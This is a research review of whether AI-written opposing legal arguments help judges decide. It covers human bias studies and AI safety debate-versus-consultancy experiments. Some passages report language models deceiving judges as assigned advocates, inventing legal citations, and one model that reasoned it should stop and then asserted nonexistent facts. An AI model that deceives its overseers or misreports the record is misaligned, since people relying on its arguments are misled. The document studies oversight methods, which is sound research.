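In *Discovery and Presentation of Evidence in Adversary and Nonadversary Proceedings*, Lind, Thibaut and Walker (1973) studied the lawyer's role rather than the judge's. They had 104 first-year law students buy facts about a similar fight, each costing more than the last, and then choose which to pass on to the judge. Half the students represented one of the parties and expected to earn more if it won. The other half had instructions to help the judge reach a fair and accurate decision.

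The partisans searched harder only when their case was weak. When 25% of the facts favoured their side, they bought about 26 facts on average, compared with about 20 for the students who served the court. Partisans also told the judge almost nothing that hurt their own client. If the facts were evenly balanced, the omissions on the two sides cancelled out. But if the facts split 25 to 75, a pair of partisans gave the judge a split of about 36 to 64, so an advantage of three to one looked like less than two to one. Pairs who served the court preserved the original split. The distortion did not come with more information, since the judge received about the same number of different facts under every arrangement.

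Lind and colleagues saw a possible merit in this. If the first evidence found is unrepresentative, further investigation by the weaker side will tend to correct it. They saw less merit in pairing one partisan with one neutral lawyer, except where the policy is to give one party, such as a criminal defendant, a constant advantage. That arrangement turned an even split into 60 to 40 in favour of the partisan's client, and a split of 75 to 25 into 88 to 12. An adjudicator who reads a neutral memo and then asks a model for only one side's best case is in much the same position.

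The omissions should also occur with advocate models, because they follow from the instruction to argue for a side, but the extra investigation may not. Diamond and Zeisel doubted that it occurs even with real lawyers, who have other clients and may settle a weak case instead of working harder on it. A language model has no other clients, but it also gains nothing from investigating further. If the adjudicator asks for two briefs of equal length, the evidence could look even more balanced than 36 to 64.

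Michael Block, Jeffrey Parker, Olga Vyborna and Libor Dusek (2000) compared how often inquisitorial and adversarial procedures revealed a fact that one party wanted to hide. Inquisitorial procedure did better when only that party knew the fact, and adversarial procedure did better when the opponent had some related information. Both results depend on someone questioning the person who knows. An advocate model questions nobody, so the experiment is weak evidence for or against paired arguments. The model could, however, look for hints in the record and suggest questions for the adjudicator to ask the parties.

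Human advocates also come to believe their own side. Spamann (2024) describes an earlier study of a moot court competition, in which law students argue an invented appeal. The students had spent a median of more than 30 hours on the case, and their predictions of the outcome still leaned toward the side they had argued. Spamann found the same bias in students who had just started reading the relevant law. Reminding students to step back and predict as neutral observers had no detectable effect.

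Expert witnesses can also be biased towards the side they work for. UVA Health's *Bias in the Courtroom* describes an experiment in which 118 experts attended two days of training. Those who returned weeks later all scored the same four files on sexually violent offenders. Half believed they were working for the prosecution and half for the defence, and their scores differed accordingly. *The Adversarial Bias* (2025), a review article, argues that playing an adversarial role distorts how people interpret evidence as well as what they conclude from it. If a judge assigns a law clerk to write one side's best case, the clerk may therefore come to believe it. Having a language model write the case avoids this, which is a modest advantage of machine-written arguments.

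### Whether listeners can tell who is right

Mathematics problems have a known correct answer, which the tavern case lacked. Boudreau and McCubbins (2008), in *Nothing But the Truth*, gave 324 students two-option questions from the SAT, an American university entrance exam, with 60 seconds for each. Students earned 50 cents for a right answer and lost the same amount for a wrong one. For each question, two of the students saw the correct answer and advised the rest. One adviser made money when the listeners answered correctly and the other when they answered wrongly, but the listeners did not know which adviser was which.

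Recommendations without arguments helped mainly when both advisers named the same answer, which made a correct choice about 37 percentage points more likely. Paired arguments can't provide this agreement, because one advocate always has to defend the wrong answer.

In another version, each adviser had three chances to give reasons and reply to the other. The honest adviser always told the truth and the other always lied, so the listeners always read conflicting advice, as they would with paired arguments followed by rebuttals. The listeners were about 44 percentage points more likely to answer correctly than students who received no advice. This is probably the most encouraging result for paired arguments from before AI, but the advisers could reply to each other, which a simple pair of briefs doesn't allow.

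Boudreau and McCubbins (2009), in *Competition in the Courtroom*, then separated the easy problems from the hard ones, meaning those that fewer than half of the unaided students had answered correctly. Their estimates of what listeners earned per problem are much less encouraging:

| What listeners received | Easy problems | Hard problems |
|---|---|---|
| No advice | 29 cents | 2 cents |
| Bare recommendations | 25 cents | 13 cents |
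| Recommendations with reasons and replies | 45 cents | 12 cents |
| Recommendations, all checked | 45 cents | 38 cents |
| Recommendations, checked half the time | 50 cents | −9 cents |

On hard problems, listeners did no better when advisers gave reasons and replies than when they gave only recommendations. Boudreau and McCubbins suspect that the listeners could not follow the reasons, or that the advisers just accused each other of lying. Listeners did far better when the experimenter checked the recommendations and replaced any false one with the right answer. But when the experimenter checked only half the time, listeners lost money on the hard problems, perhaps because they trusted advice that nobody had checked.

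Spot checks of a model's citations might create the same false confidence. Full checking would help less in court than it did in this experiment, because the experimenter knew the answer to every problem. A clerk can confirm that a precedent exists and that the model's description of it is accurate, but not that the argument built on it is right.

In Boudreau and McCubbins's experiment, the exchange of reasons helped students who were weak at mathematics and those who were strong by about the same amount. Without advice, the weaker students earned 9 cents per problem and the stronger ones 16. With the exchange of reasons, they earned 27 and 34. Boudreau and McCubbins report that the exchange closed the gap between the two groups, but the gap was 7 cents both times. It lost statistical significance only because the second estimate was less precise.

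Mock jurors have similar trouble with difficult material. Lora Levett and Margaret Bull Kovera (2008) used a written trial transcript to test whether an opposing expert helps jurors notice flawed research. Kovera writes in *Expert Evidence* that the opposing expert seemed to make jurors more sceptical of expert evidence without making them better at telling good research from bad. In an earlier study, cross-examination did not help jurors either. An adjudicator who reads paired arguments about an unfamiliar subject could likewise come to trust both sides less. This finding should apply to machine-written arguments, since the jurors were responding to written text.

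### Considering the opposite

A person can read both sides and still not weigh them evenly. In 1979, Lord, Ross and Lepper recruited 48 students, half of them for the death penalty and half against it. Each read about two studies, one suggesting that the death penalty deters murder and one suggesting that it does not. Both groups found the study that agreed with them more convincing, which psychologists call biased assimilation. By the end, each group reported holding its original view more strongly.

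Lord, Lepper and Preston (1984), in *Considering the opposite*, compared two instructions for reducing the bias. They told some participants to be as fair and unbiased as possible, and others to ask themselves whether they would have judged a study the same way if it had produced the opposite result. That question reduced the bias more than the appeal to fairness did. The two experiments, one on social issues and one on impressions of other people's personalities, had 150 participants in total.

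The students in the 1979 experiment received opposing material and judged it by whatever standards came naturally. Those in the 1984 experiment had to imagine that the same study, with the same method, had produced the opposite result. This exposes a double standard, because a method is equally sound whether or not its result is welcome.

Paired arguments on their own are closer to the 1979 task, but an adjudicator can use them in a way that is more like the 1984 task without needing a human advocate. For example, a judge persuaded by a landlord's argument from the literal wording of a lease could ask whether an equally literal argument would have been persuasive if it had favoured the tenant. Supplied text may also help, since materials that made the opposite possibility more salient reduced bias in 1984 too.

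Mussweiler, Strack and Pfeiffer applied the idea to anchors, which are numbers that pull an estimate toward them even when they carry little information. In 2000, they asked German car experts to value a used car after hearing either a high or a low figure. The two groups' average estimates differed by about 1,000 marks. When the experts first listed reasons why the figure might be wrong, the difference fell to about 350 marks. The experts had to think of the reasons themselves, and reading a list written by a model may not work as well. Zenker (2018) lists this technique among ways to reduce bias in legal decisions, under the name "devil's advocate", although here the decision-makers come up with the opposing arguments themselves.

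Later research makes the 1979 result look less alarming. Guess and Coppock (2020) ran three survey experiments and found no evidence that contrary information strengthens people's original views. The 1979 study had only 48 students and relied on their own reports of how their views had changed, which is a weak measure. People may still overrate evidence that supports their views. For an adjudicator with strong views, paired arguments are more likely to change very little than to backfire.

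### Assigned and sincere dissent

Organisations have tried several ways of building disagreement into decisions, including devil's advocacy, in which someone criticises the proposed plan, and dialectical inquiry, in which someone develops a rival plan from opposite assumptions and decision-makers weigh the two. Charles Schwenk's 1990 meta-analysis, a statistical summary of earlier experiments, compared both methods with an expert recommendation that nobody challenged. Devil's advocacy led to better decisions than the unchallenged recommendation, but dialectical inquiry did not reliably do so.

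This counts somewhat against paired arguments, which resemble dialectical inquiry more than devil's advocacy because each side gets a complete case. A critique of the judge's own draft is closer to devil's advocacy, the method that did well. However, David Schweiger, William Sandberg and James Ragan (1986) found that both methods led to better recommendations than simply seeking consensus, and that dialectical inquiry was better than devil's advocacy at bringing out sound assumptions. The consensus groups were the most satisfied, so satisfaction with a procedure is a poor guide to whether it helps. The ranking of the two methods seems to depend on the task and the comparison, so Schwenk's averages are not enough to rule out paired arguments.

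Charlan Nemeth, Keith Brown and John Rogers (2001) tested whether a dissenter's sincerity matters by comparing a sincere dissenter with three kinds of devil's advocate, including one assigned to argue a position that the group knew he or she already held. The sincere dissenter led the others to produce more and better solutions than any of the devil's advocates did. Related work by Nemeth's group found that a devil's advocate can prompt people to think of more support for their initial view. A plausible explanation is that people feel they have to answer someone who disagrees with them, but can treat a role-player's objections as a formality. After hearing those objections, they may also feel that they have given the other side a fair hearing.

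A model told to argue for a side is a very pure form of assigned dissent, since everyone knows that a different prompt would have produced the opposite argument. The adjudicator loses any benefit of facing a person with real convictions, and has to take the argument seriously for its content, without social pressure to do so. The lack of conviction and pressure may matter less for a judge working alone than for a committee drifting toward agreement. Courts also rely on assigned dissent already, because lawyers argue for whoever their client is, and judges do not discount an argument merely because the lawyer might privately disagree with it.

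### Anchors, framing and order in sitting judges

Most participants in these experiments were students, but judges can also be influenced by an irrelevant number. Chris Guthrie, Jeffrey Rachlinski and Andrew Wistrich (2001) tested 167 US federal magistrate judges with short written cases. In one, a plaintiff had suffered severe injuries. Some judges first had to rule on a meritless motion to dismiss the case on the ground that the damages fell below the $75,000 minimum for federal court. Those judges awarded $882,000 on average, compared with $1,249,000 for judges who never saw the motion.

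Another case tested framing with a settlement offer that looked like a gain from the plaintiff's side and a loss from the defendant's. About 40% of the judges who saw it from the plaintiff's side recommended settling, compared with 25% of those who saw it from the defendant's. Guthrie and colleagues concluded that judges were less susceptible to framing than other people, but about as susceptible to anchors.

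Both effects are well established in the general population. Richard Klein and colleagues (2014) repeated classic experiments on anchoring and on the framing of gains and losses with more than 6,000 participants in 36 samples. Both effects replicated, although the framing effect was smaller than in the original study.

An anchor can affect sentencing even when it looks irrelevant. Birte Englich, Thomas Mussweiler and Fritz Strack (2006) had German legal professionals roll a pair of dice to determine the prosecutor's sentencing demand in a shoplifting case. The dice were loaded to total either 3 or 9. Participants who rolled a 3 chose an average sentence of about five months, and those who rolled a 9 chose about eight. In earlier work, the same researchers found that the defence also demands a longer sentence when the prosecution does. The defence speaks after the prosecution in German courts,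 so speaking last also has a disadvantage.

Rachlinski, Wistrich and Guthrie (2015) found that judges gave shorter sentences when they had to express them in months instead of years, and that the order in which they sentenced two unrelated offenders affected the sentences they gave.

These effects should carry over to machine-written arguments almost unchanged, because they come from the number or wording itself, not from the person who supplied it. A model-written argument for $5 million in damages provides an anchor just as a lawyer's would. A low figure in the opposing argument may offset it, but there is no reason to expect the two to cancel exactly. Adjudicators can write down their own estimates before reading either argument, or instruct the models to leave out figures.

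Wistrich, Guthrie and Rachlinski (2005) also found that judges often could not disregard information they knew was inadmissible, such as a privileged conversation between a lawyer and a client, though they managed it in some of the cases. Likewise, a judge who reads a persuasive precedent that a language model invented may still be partly influenced by it after learning that it does not exist. It would be safer for someone else to check the citations before the judge reads the arguments. Schlegel's framework leaves that check until long after the judge has asked for the opposing arguments.

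## Experiments in which people judge between AI advocates

Since 2022, AI safety researchers have run several experiments in which people read opposing arguments and choose between a right and a wrong answer. These experiments have little to do with courts, but language models write both sides in the later ones, so they provide the most direct evidence on whether paired arguments help.

### Short arguments and hidden texts

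The first results were discouraging. In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) paid 14 freelance writers to argue for the right or the wrong answer to questions about long passages, mostly science fiction stories. Each argument had at most 500 characters and came with one to three short quotations. Then 194 online workers answered the questions, with 90 seconds for each. They had the story alone, the story with both sides' quotations, or the story with both the quotations and the arguments. The quotations helped, and workers did best when they had them without the arguments.

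This comparison comes closer to a neutral-memo control than any of the later experiments. Workers saw the same evidence with and without the arguments, although the quotations were not neutral because each writer picked ones that suited their side. An adjudicator might likewise get as much from a list of the passages each side would rely on as from two written cases. However, the workers were in a hurry, and the two arguments did not respond to each other.

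Later that year the team added counter-arguments in *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022). Sixteen judges who had done well in a pilot had up to five minutes per judgment. They chose the right answer 74.8% of the time with the story and quotations, and 72.2% of the time when they also had arguments and counter-arguments, a difference that could easily be chance. When the scoring strongly encouraged judges to abstain unless they were sure, the arguments barely changed how often they were wrong.

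Judges in both experiments could look at the story, but those in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) could not. The debaters had the whole story, while the judge saw only the question, two possible answers and what the debaters wrote, including quotations that the software marked as verbatim. Because the stories were fictional, judges almost never had a prior opinion. They could question the debaters and decide when to end the session. With human debaters, most of them students from New York University's debate team, judges were right 84% of the time, compared with 74% in consultancy, where the assigned answer was wrong half the time. The average debate revealed about 3.5% of the story.

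Debate's advantage over consultancy disappeared when GPT-4 replaced the human advocates. Judges were then right 78% of the time with debate and 80% with consultancy. GPT-4 quoted much less of the story than people did, often repeated quotations, and was bad at deceiving judges. Judges were right 87% of the time when a GPT-4 consultant defended the wrong answer and only 74% when it defended the right one. When a human consultant defended the wrong answer, judges were right 60% of the time. Debate's advantage therefore depends on how well a consultant can deceive the judge.

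Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, found that human judges were more accurate when models argued both sides. They used GPT-4-Turbo and the same kind of hidden story. For each argument, the model wrote 16 drafts and a second model picked the most persuasive. Judges were right 88% of the time with debate, 78% with consultancy and 60% with only the question and the answers. People who can read the stories get about 89% of such questions right. Debate and consultancy had the same 900-word limit, so extra text does not explain why debate did better.

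Two other results from this experiment are encouraging for paired arguments. Judges who could question the advocates did no better than judges who only read a finished transcript. An adjudicator reading two briefs is much like the judges who read a transcript, although the advocates in the transcript replied to each other. Khan and colleagues also varied how persuasive the advocates were, using judge models. More persuasive debaters made the judge more accurate, because the advocate with the right answer improved more than its opponent. More persuasive consultants made the judge less accurate. In Froeb and colleagues' terms, better advocacy on both sides raised λ, the court's ability to tell the better case from the worse one. This gives some support to Re's optimistic forecast, at least for questions that a quotation can settle.

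### How far a hidden story resembles a court record

A judge in court also depends on advocates who know the file better and sees only the parts they bring up, but can check their claims by opening the record and reading the precedents. Khan and colleagues' judges had only what the advocates supplied, so the rise in their accuracy from 60% to 88% includes the benefit of hearing from anyone who had read the story. Parrish and colleagues' judges, who could look at the text themselves, gained nothing from the arguments. However, those arguments were also shorter and the judges had less time, so access to the text may not fully explain the difference. Carro and colleagues describe similar results for judge models: when no information is hidden, debate does not consistently do better than letting the judge answer directly.

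The hidden-text results also rely on verified quotations. Khan and colleagues warn that without them, a debater with the wrong answer could invent a different story, and the judge could not tell. Software can check a quotation from a precedent in the same way, but it cannot so easily check whether a later case has overruled the precedent or whether the quoted sentence was only a passing remark.

Michael and colleagues found that in 46% of the human debates that ended in a wrong decision, the honest debater had failed to use important evidence. In 38% the judge had missed a clear argument from the honest side, and in 25% the judge had stopped after one round, before either debater could answer the other. Khan and colleagues also found that weak arguments for the right answer, usually with badly chosen quotations, were the most common cause of error. An adjudicator who finds one of two model-written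 cases unconvincing should therefore not assume that the position itself is weak. Asking for a second draft of the weaker case would be an easy precaution. Michael and colleagues did not find obfuscated arguments to be much of a problem, but their questions were about short stories, where a lie is hard to conceal.

### Judges who already hold a view

Unlike readers of an unknown story, adjudicators usually have opinions about the subject before they read anything. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) chose a subject on which people already disagreed. They recruited 34 people with mainstream beliefs about COVID-19 and 34 sceptics to judge whether claims about the disease were true. Experts had already checked the 121 claims against journal articles. GPT-4o argued both sides in debate, or one assigned side in consultancy, and cited sources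 that the researchers supplied. Judges gave an answer before and after three rounds, and could ask questions.

Judges' accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% across 448 debates and fell from 61.4% to 60.0% across the same number of consultancies. Among judges with mainstream beliefs, debate raised accuracy from 64.2% to 71.1%, while consultancy lowered it from 63.4% to 55.9%. Rahman and colleagues emphasise the resulting gap of 15.2 points, but about half of it arose because the lone advocate made these judges less accurate. Sceptics gained just as much from debate (62.0% to 69.0%) but also improved with consultancy (59.3% to 64.3%), so debate's advantage among them was only 4.7 points and may be due to chance.

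The 60% average for consultancy is an even mix of two very different results. Combining figures from Rahman and colleagues shows that judges ended up right about 84% of the time when the consultant argued for the true answer and about 37% when it argued for the false one. A model that gave its honest opinion would probably be right much more than half the time. If it were right 80% of the time and judges reacted in the same way, they would be right about 75% of the time, compared with 70% with debate. Judges would do equally well under the two procedures if the model were right about 70% of the time.

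In an experiment reported in *Confirmation bias* (2025), all participants saw a language model's guess, and some also saw model-written arguments for each of the two possible answers. The arguments did not improve overall accuracy. In an exploratory analysis, people who saw them did better on questions where the model's guess was wrong. Paired arguments may therefore protect against a bad recommendation but make decisions worse when the recommendation is good. Whether that trade-off is worthwhile depends on how often the model is wrong about the kind of question the adjudicator faces, and nobody knows that rate for hard legal questions.

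Judges' confidence was also more realistic after debate than after consultancy. The Brier score is the average squared difference between stated confidence and the outcome. Lower is better, and someone who always answers "50%" scores 0.25. Judges scored 0.231 after debate and 0.335 after consultancy, so their debate score was clearly better than their consultancy score but only slightly better than always answering "50%" would have been. Judges in both groups were overconfident, particularly when they said they were more than 80% sure.

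The results for judges who started out at least 70% confident are the most relevant to adjudicators with firm opinions. Of those who were right, 13.1% abandoned the right answer after debate, compared with 26.7% after consultancy. Of those who were wrong, a third corrected themselves after debate and 41.9% after consultancy, though this difference may be due to chance. Debate protected correct opinions better than a lone advocate did, but there is no sign that it corrected firm mistakes better.

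### Carro and colleagues' five experiments

Carro and colleagues (October 2026) used stronger advocates, two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and subject matter that they expected to be unfamiliar. They wrote 100 pairs of statements on ten topics in science and technology. In one pair, the true statement is that the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s and so held back an existing market. The false one is that the government paid for exploratory research and then concluded that such flights were not viable.

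Each participant first chose between two opposing general claims, such as that humans have or have not built supersonic aircraft. They then chose between the two specific statements and rated their confidence. After reading a debate in which each side had three turns of at most 100 words each, they chose again. Participants judged only one debate each and were told not to look anything up. The five experiments produced 507 human judgments. The p-values below are corrected for running many tests.

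| Procedure | Right before | Right after | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consultancy (80 people) | 51.3% | 48.8% | 1.0 |
| Debate, same question afterwards (92 people) | 41.3% | 57.6% | .028 |
| Debate, related question afterwards (89 people) | 50.6% | 58.4% | 1.0 |
| Debate, before a discussion among people (127 people) | 52.0% | 63.0% | .118 |
| Debate, before a discussion with two models (105 people) | 50.5% | 54.3% | 1.0 |
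| Debate, majority vote of three (72 groups) | 43.1% | 62.5% | .028 |
| Debate, vote weighted by confidence (72 groups) | 45.8% | 65.3% | .028 |

The second row shows the main result. In debate, 19 of the 92 people changed from the wrong answer to the right one, and 4 changed the other way. In consultancy, 16 changed to the right answer and 18 to the wrong one. Consultancy nevertheless raised average confidence from 57 to 73 out of 100, more than debate did.

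The starting accuracy of 41.3% makes the gain look larger than it probably is, because random guessing would get half of these questions right. If all 92 people had guessed at random after the debate, their accuracy would on average have risen by almost nine points, more than half of the reported gain. A group that starts low partly through bad luck will also tend to move back towards 50% when its members answer again, and there was no control group that answered twice without reading a debate in between. The final 57.6% is not clearly better than guessing either, since 92 coin tosses produce at least 53 heads about 9% of the time.

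Accuracy before the debate was low partly by design. Carro and colleagues wanted about half of the participants to hold the false general belief, and they wrote the false statements to fit it. People who held that belief chose the right statement 20% of the time before the debate and 44% afterwards, while the others went from 62% to 70%. Most of the gain therefore came from people who held the false belief, though they were still wrong more often than right after the debate.

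Other data from the same experiments strengthen the basic finding. Participants in the two discussion experiments also read a debate and answered the same question again before they talked to anyone. Across all three groups, which included 324 people, accuracy rose from 48.5% to 58.6%. Fifty-eight people changed to the right answer and 25 to the wrong one, a difference that is very unlikely to be due to chance. The gain of about ten points from a start near 50% is a better estimate of the debates' effect than the gain of sixteen points from a start of 41%.

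Carro and colleagues also suggest that the benefit carries over to related questions, but their experiment did not show this. After the debate about American policy, for example, some participants were asked whether an accident in 2000 involved a commercial supersonic flight or a test flight. Accuracy was 58.4% on these second questions, compared with 50.6% on the different questions asked beforehand, but the 58.4% was statistically indistinguishable from guessing (p = 1.0). Carro and colleagues point out that people did about equally well on the related questions and the debated ones, but the margin of error on that comparison is around 14 points in either direction.

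### Votes and discussions

The best results came from simulated votes. The researchers took individual answers from people who had read the same debate, grouped them in threes afterwards, and calculated what each group would have decided. With votes weighted by confidence, accuracy rose from 45.8% before the debate to 65.3% after it. The second figure is clearly above chance, unlike the 57.6% for individuals. Voting itself probably contributed only a few points. If three people are each right 60% of the time and make independent mistakes, their majority is right about 65% of the time.

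Real discussion did not measurably improve accuracy. Groups of people talked online for three to ten minutes with a neutral coordinator, and their accuracy went from 63.0% to 62.2%, while their average confidence rose from 66 to 71. When a person discussed the question with two models, one assigned to each statement, accuracy rose from 54.3% to 57.1%, a gain that may be due to chance. Appellate judges confer before they decide, so the group result suggests that each member of a panel should write down a provisional view after reading paired arguments and before hearing from the others. The participants were strangers in a chat room, though, and judges who have the record in front of them and must give reasons may get more out of a discussion.

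Confidence was a somewhat useful sign of accuracy. Among people who were at least 75% confident after the debate, 74% were right, compared with about 61% of all participants. In Khan and colleagues' experiment, which used verified quotations, judges who were at least 75% confident were right 94% of the time. A judge's confidence seems to deserve much more trust when the evidence they saw has been checked.

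### Models in the judge's place

Carro and colleagues repeated the procedure with judge models that were weaker than the advocates, and found no consistent benefit. GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.8% to 90.4%. Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though this could be chance, and the changes for three other commercial models were small. The accuracy of Gemma, a small open model, fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. The order of the arguments also strongly affected the smaller models. One version of Llama was right 83.3% of the time when the argument for the true statement came first and 42.4% when it came second.

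By contrast, debate had raised the accuracy of Khan and colleagues' judge models from 48% without advocates to 76%. Carro and colleagues' explanation is that debate helps most when it supplies information the judge lacks, and less when the judge has to give up an existing belief. Their own judge models probably knew most of the facts already. The researchers created mistaken judges by instructing some models to hold the false general belief. Claude Sonnet 4 then moved further towards whichever belief it had been given, so its accuracy rose from 91.4% to 93.4% with the true belief and fell from 13.1% to 8.1% with the false one. Gemini 2.5 Pro partly corrected itself, improving from 3.5% to 20.2%. Rahman and colleagues got better results from judge models given the beliefs and backgrounds of their human participants. These models reached 78.5% accuracy with debate, compared with 70.1% for the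 people themselves.

When the judge models discussed a debate in panels, those in the minority tended to give in. On panels of three copies of Claude Sonnet 4, 25.8% of minority judges who had the correct answer abandoned it, while 17.7% of those who had the wrong answer switched to the correct one. On panels that mixed different models and personas, the rates were 18.7% and 25.8%. Forcing a panel of identical models to agree lowered its accuracy from 49.0% to 44.0%. Discussion improved accuracy only on mixed panels of seven, from 58.3% to 64.3%. These results come from models, not people, but they are evidence against having several copies of one model discuss the paired arguments and then showing the adjudicator their consensus.

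### A gain over one advocate

Whenever human judges were more accurate with debate than with consultancy, the difference was about ten percentage points: 84% against 74%, 88% against 78%, 70% against 60%, and, in Carro and colleagues' experiments, 58% against 49%. The last comparison is the weakest, because they did not report a direct test of it and the difference in final accuracy (53 of 92 people against 39 of 80) could be chance.

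The results are impressively consistent, but debate can outperform consultancy by ten points just because consultancy gives judges a single advocate who defends a falsehood half the time. A neutral memo would also avoid that problem, and none of the four experiments with a consultancy condition included one. The judges may have benefited only from the facts and quotations that the advocates supplied.

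In *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making* (2026), a language model facilitated a group's discussion instead of arguing for an answer. Without the model, 15 of 46 groups reached the correct decision, compared with 26 of 46 under each of two versions of the facilitation. The tasks differ too much from those in the debate experiments to compare the size of the gains, but a model can evidently improve people's decisions without taking sides.

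*Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (Arnesen, Rein and Michael, 2024) compared debate with "double consultancy", in which the judge reads a case for each side but the advocates do not reply to each other. An adjudicator who uses two separate prompts gets almost exactly this. On hard questions, the judge, which was a model, was right 56.7% of the time with one consultant, 62.0% with two and 65.7% with debate. On easy questions the figures were 73.5%, 82.2% and 82.5%. Most of the benefit came from hearing a second side, and replies helped noticeably only on hard questions. Adjudicators would mostly use paired arguments for hard questions, so a round of replies is probably worth requesting.

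### From lay judges to adjudicators

The participants in these experiments were students, online workers and other members of the public. The most obvious difference between them and experienced adjudicators is that the adjudicators are right more often before any debate, so a debate that helps the public could make adjudicators less accurate. Among the 324 people who read Carro and colleagues' debates, 35% of those who began with the wrong answer corrected it, and 16% of those who began with the right answer abandoned it. A judge who would get 85 of 100 such questions right alone, and who changed answers at the same rates, would correct about 5 mistakes, make about 14 new ones and finish with about 77 right. At these rates, debate helps only people who would be right less than about 69% of the time without it. The threshold is about 76% on Rahman and colleagues' figures for judges with mainstream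 beliefs.

Experts would probably not change their minds at the same rates as the participants, since someone who is right for good reasons should be harder to talk out of an answer than someone who guessed. But a sample in which about half of the participants start out wrong is close to the most favourable setting for any procedure that makes people reconsider. Its results are therefore weak evidence of how paired arguments would affect an adjudicator who is usually right. Researchers should count the correct decisions that the arguments overturn as carefully as the mistakes they fix.

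The questions also had known answers, so one advocate was always defending something false. If debate works because a lie is harder to defend than to expose, it works only when one side is defending a lie. In an appeal on which competent judges disagree, both sides may be able to cite real authority and reason soundly from it, so neither has a lie to expose. Michael and colleagues say that debate might behave differently on political, ethical or ideologically charged questions. Carro and colleagues left out politically polarised subjects because they could not have scored the answers. The results apply best to questions of fact that a long record can settle, such as whether a company received notice before a deadline. They give much less support to using paired arguments on questions about what a statute means or what a policy should be.

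No published experiment appears to have given lawyers or judges a pair of arguments from AI advocates, or to have measured whether such arguments help anyone decide a legal question. The participant closest to a jurist in these experiments was a master's student in Michael and colleagues' study who had spent six years studying Jewish legal reasoning. In *Judge AI* (2026), a language model decided a case that human judges had decided in an earlier experiment, but the study did not test whether the model could help judges. Parrish and colleagues mention courtrooms as a place where people already weigh opposing arguments, but add in a footnote that they do not suggest using their method in a real one.

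## Tests of the legal arguments that models write

Debates about short stories are weak evidence of how well language models write legal arguments, but researchers have tested that separately. Paired arguments can help an adjudicator only if each is accurate, is as strong as its side allows, and includes the points that could decide the case. Models now write strong arguments on points they are given. They are less reliable about legal authority, and seem worst at noticing issues that nobody has raised.

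### Authorities that do not exist or do not fit

The best-known error rates are now out of date. *Large Legal Fictions* (2024) tested early models on US federal cases and found that they rarely declined to answer, except when asked to supply a quotation. *Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering* (2026) gives their hallucination rates as 58% for GPT-4 and 88% for Llama 2. Ho and Martin report that commercial research tools, which search a legal database before answering, did better but still hallucinated on 17% to 33% of queries in a 2024 evaluation that Ho co-wrote.

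Progress since then has been uneven. *Commit or Abstain?* (Demir, 2026) cites research on eight generations of ChatGPT models in which invented citations did not steadily become rarer. GPT-5.1 produced them more often than the best version of GPT-4o from mid-2024. In August 2026, Ho and Martin asked a Westlaw tool to compare the open meeting laws of ten states. For Pennsylvania it analysed a law on municipal pension funding instead, and for Tennessee it gave no answer. Claude Fable 5, a general-purpose model, also made mistakes, but its answer was substantially better for at least seven of the ten states. A single query provides little evidence about error rates, but this one suggests that a tool from a legal brand is not necessarily accurate.

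Demir's own experiment tests what models do when the right authority is not among the ones they have found, which must often happen to a model arguing for one side. American judges often cite a case and add its holding in brackets. Demir removed the holding from 5,314 such passages and had models choose the right one from a list. For 1,670 of the passages, the list contained only wrong holdings and the option "none of these". Six text-writing models picked a wrong holding in 38% to 86% of those passages. Most were small, cheap models on their lowest reasoning settings, and the worst result came from GPT-4o-mini, an old model. The strongest current models would probably do better, but Demir's prompt was neutral, and an instruction to argue for one side may well make a model more likely to cite something anyway.

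Many wrong citations refer to real cases. Demir cites a public tracker that had recorded AI hallucinations in 2,203 court matters, including 1,264 from 2026. In 933 of the 2,203, someone cited a real authority for a proposition it does not support. The tracker cannot provide an error rate, because its count also rises as more people use AI and more courts look for mistakes. But it shows that confirming that a case exists is not enough. *Legal LLM Hallucination Should Be Evaluated as Failure of Legal Warrant* (2026) argues that researchers should test whether an authority supports the specific claim, given the jurisdiction, the date and the stage of the proceedings. For example, a dissent can be real and accurately quoted, but it does not bind the court as a controlling statute does.

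Small error rates also compound across citations. If 5% of a model's citations are wrong and each of two arguments cites ten authorities, the chance that all 20 citations are correct is 0.95²⁰, or about 36%.

### Whether a model stops when it has no case

Li Zhang, Kevin Ashley and colleagues at the University of Pittsburgh have tested models on three-step arguments, which are closer to paired arguments than multiple-choice questions are. Their cases concern trade secrets. Each case is a list of facts from a standard set of 26, such as that an employee agreed not to disclose information, and each fact favours one side. The model receives a current case and two precedents. It first argues for the plaintiff, citing a precedent that shares helpful facts with the current case. It then argues for the defendant, pointing out how that precedent differs and citing the other one. Finally, it replies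 for the plaintiff.

Zhang, Gray and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Faithfulness and Abstention*, gave eight models three tests, each with 30 sets of cases. When the precedents supported an argument, the models rarely invented facts or attributed them to the wrong case. GPT-4o's errors of this kind equalled 0.4% of the number of facts supplied on the standard test, and the weakest model's equalled just under 10% on a harder one. This is encouraging, but the models were copying from a short list, which is much easier than working from a long record.

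In the last test, the current case had no facts in common with either precedent, and the prompt included an instruction to state this and stop. GPT-4o stopped 87% of the time. Three of the eight models never stopped, and Llama 3 70B stopped once in 30 attempts. A version of DeepSeek-R1 wrote in its reasoning that it should stop if there were no common facts, then asserted two that did not exist.

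Zhang and Ashley (2025), in *Mitigating Manipulation and Enhancing Persuasion*, repeated the test with different prompts and shorter lists of facts. This time GPT-4o never stopped in 90 attempts, so whether a model stops when it has no case seems to depend heavily on the set-up. Using separate advocates for the plaintiff and the defendant hardly helped, but adding a checker did. The checker was another copy of the model that compared each argument with the supplied facts and could end the exchange. The table shows how often the advocates correctly stopped when there were no shared facts, and when the precedents had gone against the side that was supposed to cite them.

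| Model | No shared facts, no checker | No shared facts, checker | Wrong outcomes, no checker | Wrong outcomes, checker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0% | 13% | 0% | 73% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0% | 27% | 0% | 92% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 7% | 88% | 1% | 88% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0% | 42% | 1% | 92% |

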